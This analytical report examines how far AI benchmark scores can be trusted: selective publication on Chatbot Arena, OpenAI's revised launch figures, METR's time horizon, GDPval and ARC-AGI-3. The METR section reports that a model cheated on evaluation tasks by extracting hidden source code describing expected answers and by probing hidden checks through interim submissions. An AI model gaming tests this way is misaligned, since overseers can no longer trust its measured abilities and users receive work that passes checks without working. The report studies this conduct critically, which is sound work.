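A company can get a flattering score without breaking any rule by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Every score contains some luck, and the version with the highest score has usually been luckier than the others. If all the versions are equally good and their errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve:

expected best score = true score + m × standard error

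| Versions tried | m |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Any one version has about a 2% chance of scoring at least two standard errors above its true level. With 27 versions, the chance that at least one does is about 46%, and the highest score will on average be two standard errors too high.

The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), in which Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers. To find models being tested secretly, they also collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025, including the unnamed models' answers about their own identity. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, all tested in the weeks before Llama 4's release, and 10 to Google. They also attributed 16 versions on a separate image leaderboard to Meta, bringing its total to 43. The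 researchers found none from university laboratories.

Singh and colleagues then tried the method themselves. Many of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

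LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the scores of the identical copies have overlapping margins of error, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that keeps the higher score is exploiting that noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 21 points too high, enough to raise its predicted share of the votes against an equally good model from 50% to 53%.

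LMArena's case is stronger on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, but they report it as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. By the table's arithmetic, the first figure requires a standard deviation in scores of about 65 points and the second only about 27. LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread arbitrarily and that this choice determined their result. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough check gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 should gain about 14.

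The gain also shrinks as new visitors vote on the chosen version, because their votes had no part in the choice. For companies that had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. This helps, but if a version was chosen on its first 2,000 votes and LMArena pools old and new votes, half of the original gain will remain when LMArena removes the label.

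A company that publishes the score of its best version selects for real differences between versions as well as for luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in LMArena's defence, distinguishes the two and says that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable if "best" means the model voters prefer. But it is a problem for claims about general ability, because the winning version may simply have a style that voters like. The emoticons in Llama 4's answers fit this explanation.

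Developers can also train on what visitors to Arena type. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its results on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. Still, the experiment shows that training can more than double a score on one kind of test without much improvement on others.

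The two sides disagree about whether the rules were fair. Singh and colleagues say that only favoured companies knew they could test many versions privately. LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024, that anyone could test models this way, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. In its first response, it emphasised that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison replied that this missed the point, because a company could still test dozens of versions and release the winner while the other scores stayed hidden.

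### The edits to OpenAI's Astra page

OpenAI published its Astra launch page on 3 September 2026, took it down, and reposted it later that afternoon with different figures. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page. The table adds the figures the page showed on 5 September.

| Figure | First copy, 3 September | Late afternoon | Fortune, 4 September | 5 September |
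|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, new ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, so a lower hallucination rate is better. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

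OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. That is plausible for some of the changes. The corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so 87.8% means 36 solved, 78% means 32, and Astra's 97.6% means 40. A difference of four problems made Fable look almost ten points worse.

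Noise explains the hallucination rates less well. A new run would be unlikely to bring both models back to exactly their original figures, so OpenAI probably switched between two existing sets of results. The change from 4.2% to 2% is small in percentage points but halves the reported rate. Readers can't judge whether chance could account for it, because OpenAI didn't publish the number of questions. With 100 questions, the standard error of a 4.2% rate would be about two points, so the difference could easily be chance, but with 10,000 it would be 0.2 points, and chance would be a very poor explanation.

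Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, raised this problem with Forlini. They said the system card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omits even the number of items. They also said that a company can rerun tests very quickly under different conditions and that the results are "better for their marketing". People in the industry call this benchmaxxing.

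Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at the AI company Snorkel AI, defended late changes. He said the model version, its computing allowance, the harness and the grading are all typically still changing in the last days before a launch, so he wasn't surprised that the scores changed. But he wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revised a figure. His defence accounts for changes between a draft and a published page, but less well for figures that kept changing after publication.

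The draft that OpenAI gave reporters listed 98.6% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but the published page listed 99.9%. These match ARC Prize's scores with the Provider Adapter at max and high effort, respectively. OpenAI apparently replaced the result from its top setting with the best result from any setting. This fits a note on the page that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Meta did something similar on a larger scale with 27 models. Astra's score rose by only 1.3 points, but the note applies to other rows too, and most readers will not know how many settings OpenAI tried for each.

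OpenAI gave two explanations of Sol's ExploitBench scores that are hard to reconcile. It told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. But in a footnote on its page, it attributes the 5.5% to a limit of 300 turns, which customers would not face. If both explanations are right, neither score is realistic. The test has only 20 software flaws, so the gap between the scores is little more than one flaw.

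TNW concluded that the changes mostly favoured OpenAI, but the evidence for that is mixed. Lowering Fable's FrontierMath score helped Astra, but raising Sol's ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement look smaller. OpenAI also raised the scores of two Anthropic models on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI's clearer fault was making the changes without telling readers.

### Missing answers

A score also depends on how the tester treats questions the model fails to answer. When ARC Prize ran the released version of o3 at high effort, it got answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were correct. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give a score of about 30%. Neither figure is a good estimate, because the earliest answers tended to be for easier puzzles. ARC Prize published the details but kept the result off its leaderboard.

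Epoch AI had similar trouble when it tested Grok 4, which scored 2%. Network errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally marked such problems wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, so without the errors it could have scored anywhere from 2% to 19%. Both organisations reported the failures, so readers can correct for them, which they can't do when a company publishes only a percentage.

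### Whether anyone has repeated the result

ARC Prize and Epoch AI could retest o3 because they had their own questions and the released model was available to buy. OpenAI's hallucination test is internal, so outsiders can't repeat it. The nearest substitute is another hallucination test. TNW reports that on Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92%. The drop is consistent with OpenAI's claim that hallucinations became less common, but 51% is more than ten times OpenAI's figure of 4.2%. The two tests evidently use very different questions or definitions, and it would be a serious misreading of either to say that "Astra hallucinates 4.2% of the time".

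For FrontierMath, Epoch AI publishes its testing code, its exact prompt and twelve sample problems. This lets anyone check the method, but reproducing the score requires access to the private problems. A summary of a retest can differ from the original record, so it is worth checking the record itself. TNW reported that François Chollet gave Astra's standard ARC-AGI-3 score as 66% in a post, but his own organisation's table had 62.7%.

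### Which remedies check a capability claim

The most direct check on a claim about what a model can do is to have the benchmark's owner run the test. The owner can test every company's models under the same conditions and keep the questions secret. But owners often depend on the companies they test. ARC Prize thanked OpenAI for the credits that paid for extra testing of o3, and Epoch AI could not name its funder without permission. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines evaluators that keep part of their testing process hidden, including Chatbot Arena and the company Scale AI. Outside evaluators therefore need to answer the same questions about money and access as developers do.

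Reporting standards make a selective score easier to spot. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every result permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to a small number of private versions at once, such as three. Epoch AI's dated list of changes to FrontierMath is a good model for the disclosure that Vincent Sunn Chen wanted. In November 2025, Epoch AI recorded there that it had given models ten times as much text to work with, changed the test's version number and retested a selection of recent models. A standard like this would have made the Astra edits unremarkable, but it can't show that a figure is correct, because the company still runs the test and writes the report.

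In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could see things other outsiders can't, such as unreleased models, failed runs and the number of versions tried. Whether they would check claims about AGI depends on the terms they work under. If their job is limited to safety, they may never examine a launch page, and if the company must approve what they publish, readers will learn only what it allows. Needing approval can also delay disclosure, as it did with FrontierMath, when Epoch AI waited weeks for permission to disclose one fact.

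Audit laws such as Illinois SB 315 are aimed at safety procedures, so an auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety plan, not whether its benchmark scores are fair. Passing or failing the audit therefore doesn't show whether the scores on the company's website are accurate. Test results do matter to an audit when a safety rule depends on what a model can do. OpenAI says, for instance, that Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, which called for stronger safeguards. In such cases a company may be tempted to understate a model's ability, whereas on a launch page it may be tempted to overstate it. An audit designed to catch one may miss the other.

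### What outsiders cannot check

Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private versions but never saw their final scores, so they couldn't calculate how much selection had helped Llama 4. Outsiders can't see the scores of other unreleased models either, so if a company says its best system is still in the laboratory, they can't confirm or disprove the claim.

Companies also keep most of their models' reasoning private. Reading it may help an evaluator tell whether a model worked out an answer or recognised the question. Glazer had the reasoning from the high-scoring run of the smaller version of o3. He described it as extremely long and said the model did a pretty good job of catching its own mistakes. This is useful evidence that the model worked out its answers, but the public has only his description of the reasoning.

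Training data is the hardest of the three to check. The *Meta Transparency Report*, by the research centre Stanford CRFM, gave Meta a score of zero on whether it names the five largest public datasets behind its models. Meta disclosed only that Llama 4 Scout was trained on about 40 trillion tokens of public, licensed and company data. Even a full list of sources would be difficult to search at that scale.

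Testers can partly avoid contamination by using questions that did not exist when the model was trained. OpenAI did this for Astra because older software flaws might have appeared in its training data. Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but 39% on the new version, which uses flaws from June to August 2026. Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination of the old test may explain some of the drop, but the scores can't show how much, because some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, as OpenAI warns.

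## Judging what a high score shows

A high score may be poor evidence of AGI even if the company ran the test honestly and outsiders can repeat the result. The strength of the evidence depends on what the test measures and whether the system does equally well on other tasks.

### Construct validity and predictive validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. GSM8K, for example, is a set of school mathematics word problems that its makers called useful for probing informal reasoning. A model must understand the text, work out the steps and do the arithmetic, so it may get a problem wrong by failing at any of these. It may also get a problem right from memory, and models did significantly worse when researchers wrote new questions of the same kind. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) conclude that GSM8K is generally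 a valid test of school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

Predictive validity is how well a test's scores predict performance elsewhere. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) generated tests for individual occupations and checked whether models' scores predicted their results in the same occupations on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. The rank correlation averaged 0.67, where 1 would mean that both tests always ranked the models in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. But GDPval is also a test, so the result doesn't show that either test predicts how a model will do in a real job.

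A variable can predict scores well without measuring any ability. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that a model's release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor behind 12 benchmarks. Release date is a good predictor because newer models are usually better.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, studied how often test makers justify their tests. They began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A language model then screened out clearly unsuitable papers, and 29 experts examined the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper, an expert answered 21 questions about the ability tested, the tasks, the scoring and the authors' claims.

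| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they tested | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even among the papers that gave a definition, 47.8% defined something whose meaning researchers dispute. The percentages are approximate because two experts who read the same paper often disagreed. Their agreement on a random sample of 46 papers was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewed papers are older than ARC-AGI-3 and GDPval, so readers have to assess those separately.

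### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

In March 2026, before any model came close to saturating ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize warned that doing so would not be "proof of achieving AGI". In September it added that the games have a narrow format and closed, deterministic rules and goals. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player who has worked out a rule can rely on it. A closed game has a fixed way to win. A manager has neither advantage when customers change their minds and staff disagree about the aim.

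The point about closed games follows from ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which covers any skill that a person can acquire. ARC Prize says the games test exploring, modelling how the environment works, finding the goal, and planning how to reach it. Learning a profession requires all four, but also months of remembering and dealing with other people. According to TNW, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

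ARC Prize could also have cited Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness, because it expects a future AGI to solve the games under those conditions.

### The case for generality

ARC Prize also called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, and a supporter of the AGI claim can make a good argument from the same results. The semi-private games were unfamiliar and came without instructions, so Astra had no set procedure to follow. In one game, it wrote notes in a shorthand it made up as it played, listing which coordinates operate which mechanism and then the steps for extending one part and retracting others. A person faced with an unfamiliar machine would do much the same, and on most levels Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline. If general intelligence is the ability to cope with something new, these results are direct evidence of it.

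How strong that evidence is depends on how easily a system without general intelligence could get the same score. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is AGI, and that an AGI would pass the test 95% of the time. If other systems would pass only 2% of the time, the chance that a system which passes is AGI rises to:

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 84%

If other systems would pass 30% of the time, the same calculation gives only 26%. Supporters and critics of the AGI claim can therefore agree on Astra's score but draw very different conclusions from it. Astra's results on other kinds of test can help settle the question, because if a system excels at the games but struggles on those, passing the games does not require general intelligence.

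### Two indicators that disagree

OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with Astra, on the same Standard harness. But both models scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index on launch day. The company's original summary, preserved in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, described their performance on the index as "similar".

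The two indicators measure different things. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar games. The index is a weighted average of tests of work, coding, science and general knowledge, mostly in English text. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology, the version used at the launch, 4.1.1, gave 34% of the weight to tasks in which the model acts for itself, 24% each to coding and scientific reasoning, and 18% to general abilities. A model could become much better at exploring a game without learning any more physics. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, the index has no value that represents human level.

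The total stayed the same even though its parts changed a lot. Astra's hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. This measure has a weight of 4%, so the fall should have raised the total by 0.04 × 41, or about 1.6 points. Astra did worse than Sol on professional tasks, banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, and these losses evidently cancelled out this gain and any others.

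Artificial Analysis then changed the index, and the result changed too.

| Index version | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1, at the launch | 61 | 61 |
| 4.3, days later | 47 | 53 |

Neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis said in its announcement of version 4.3 that it had made the coding tasks harder and replaced the banking test, one of those on which Astra had done worse than Sol. On the new coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 59.1% and Sol 39.9%. The test had a weight of 10%, so that difference accounts for 1.9 points of Astra's six-point lead. Astra's lower hallucination rate, which now had a weight of 5%, accounts for about two more.

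Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the revision, which was meant to reduce saturation and make the tests harder to game. Private tasks or answers now made up 45% of the weight. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had rewritten its account of Astra to report a six-point gain over Sol. Articles that called Astra's score flat, including one by Live Science, were correct about the older version of the index. Artificial Analysis's page for Astra later gave a score of 57. Anyone quoting the index therefore needs to state its version.

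Benchmark results usually agree more than this. Zhu analysed results from July 2026 for 96 model configurations tested on all 12 benchmarks, and found an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks. But those configurations ranged widely in ability. Results can agree about which models are generally strong and still disagree about whether a company's latest model is better than its previous one.

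### METR's time horizon

To estimate how long a task a model can complete, METR gives it more than 100 software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. With t as the time a person needs, H as the horizon and b as the steepness of the curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H / t)))

When a task takes a person H hours, the formula gives 50%, so H is the model's "50% time horizon". A model with a horizon of 8 hours and a b of 0.6 should complete about 86% of one-hour tasks, 65% of four-hour tasks and 35% of 16-hour tasks. The 8 hours are a person's working time, not the model's. An 8-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can replace someone for a day, since it fails half of the tasks that take that long.

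METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three very different results because the model often cheated. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden checks contained.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
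| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The lowest estimate assumes that Sol could not have solved any of those tasks without cheating, and the highest assumes that it could have solved all of them. The middle estimate leaves the attempts out, which avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, the most informative ones for a strong model. Its interval therefore extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. For practical purposes the standard method is the most sensible, because an employer who asks for working software has no use for a program that passes the checks without working.

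Measurements of leading models are uncertain even without much cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to set a clear upper limit. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The method is more stable for models well within the range it can measure. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January with a larger set of tasks, most results fell within the earlier intervals.

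Lee's more basic objection is that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In many jobs people have to decide what needs doing, and they may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

METR's November update addressed part of this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers abilities that could speed up AI research, using a new suite that includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America,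 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

By November several models had nearly perfect scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the models METR tested still failed at research that required judgement. This weakens the inference from a high ARC-AGI-3 score to general intelligence. Designing a useful evaluation is hard for most people too, so the failure doesn't prove that a model lacks ordinary human intelligence. The philosophy result is stronger evidence of a gap because it includes a comparison with people.

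### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ordinary paid work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. The test compares a model's finished work, such as a report or spreadsheet, with an expert's. In 2025 the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality. Results improved with greater reasoning effort, more background information and better supporting software, so a GDPval score, like any other, needs to be reported with the settings used.

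Tech Trenches reported that OpenAI published no GDPval score for Astra, which is plausible because GDPval is not among the five tests that OpenAI charted at the top of its launch page. But Artificial Analysis ran its own version, GDPval-AA, which rates models by having a panel of AI models compare pairs of submissions. In September, it reported that Astra was about 45 points below Sol. On the usual scale for such ratings, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. At the launch, TNW had reported a drop of roughly 80 points, which would mean about 39%.

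The drop may partly reflect how long Astra worked on each task. It took 24 turns on average, while Sol took 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. A model that stops early may be able to do better work than it submits. For a customer, though, the weaker work is a disadvantage unless a different instruction fixes it. Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol on AA-Briefcase, a test built from office projects lasting several weeks. A new model can therefore score higher than an older one on one test of office work and lower on another.

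The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video production. Human assessors decide whether a client would accept the result. The best AI agent at the time completed only 2.5% of the projects to that standard, although the best models on GDPval were approaching expert quality. Evidently, a system that could finish a well-described task couldn't necessarily deliver a whole project. The 2.5% figure is now more than a year old and predates Astra, so it doesn't show what current systems can do.

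### From mental abilities to useful work

Burnell and colleagues expect the ten mental faculties they identify to matter at work. They suggest, for example, that a system would struggle with long tasks if it could not plan, and with complex dealings with people if it had poor social understanding. But they acknowledge that "empirical work is still needed" to demonstrate these relationships.

Zhu's study comes close to such a test, though it used ordinary benchmarks rather than the ten faculties. Zhu asked whether four economic benchmarks, including GDPval, measure anything that general tests don't. Factor analysis suggested that they don't, because the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then hid each economic score in turn and tried to predict it from the other 11 tests. Three separate factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one general factor when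 Zhu used the most accurate methods, but worse when Zhu used methods based on decision trees.

This is weak support for publishing a profile of abilities instead of a single score. The 11 tests used for each prediction included the other economic benchmarks, which may have made the scores easier to predict. Like *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, the study predicts scores on one test from scores on others, and neither measured whether employers got more useful work from higher-scoring models.

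A direct study would score many unrelated models on the ten faculties, give them real work, and check whether the faculty scores predict the quality of the results. It would also have to control for release date, because newer models tend to do better on everything. Otherwise, a planning test could appear to predict success at real work only because newer models do better at both.

### What makes an indicator reliable

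Bean and colleagues want test makers to publish a completed checklist with each benchmark and explain every item they skip. A reader can judge an existing indicator with a shorter list. Its makers should say what ability it measures, use tasks that the systems have not seen, and compare the results with people's. Repeated tests should give similar results, someone other than the developer should verify them, and there should be evidence that the scores predict performance elsewhere. The table applies these criteria to four indicators, all of which are weakest on the last one.

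| Criterion | ARC-AGI-3 | Artificial Analysis's index | METR's time horizon | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated construct | Clear: efficient learning in unfamiliar games | Loose: "language model intelligence", with a changing set of tests | Clear: length of software tasks completed half the time | Clear: quality of finished professional work |
| Unseen tasks | Yes for the semi-private games, though they may leak | Partly: 45% of the weight in version 4.3 | Partly: Sol extracted hidden information from some tasks | No for the 220 published tasks |
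| Human baseline | Yes: members of the public who finished each level | None for the whole index | Yes: the time skilled people take | Yes in OpenAI's version; Artificial Analysis now anchors its scale to an AI model |
| Repeatability | Uncertain: one run for each setting | Mixed: several runs on some tests, but new versions change the gaps between models | Good within its range, poor for the strongest models | Uncertain: reports of Astra's drop ranged from 45 to 80 points |
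| Outside verification | Yes: ARC Prize runs the official tests | Yes: Artificial Analysis runs the tests | Yes, though OpenAI had to approve METR's post on Sol | Partly: OpenAI made the test, and Artificial Analysis runs its own version |
| Link to performance elsewhere | Not shown for real work | Its tests predict one another, but not yet results at work | Not shown for work that needs judgement | Resembles real work, but no shown link to employers' results |
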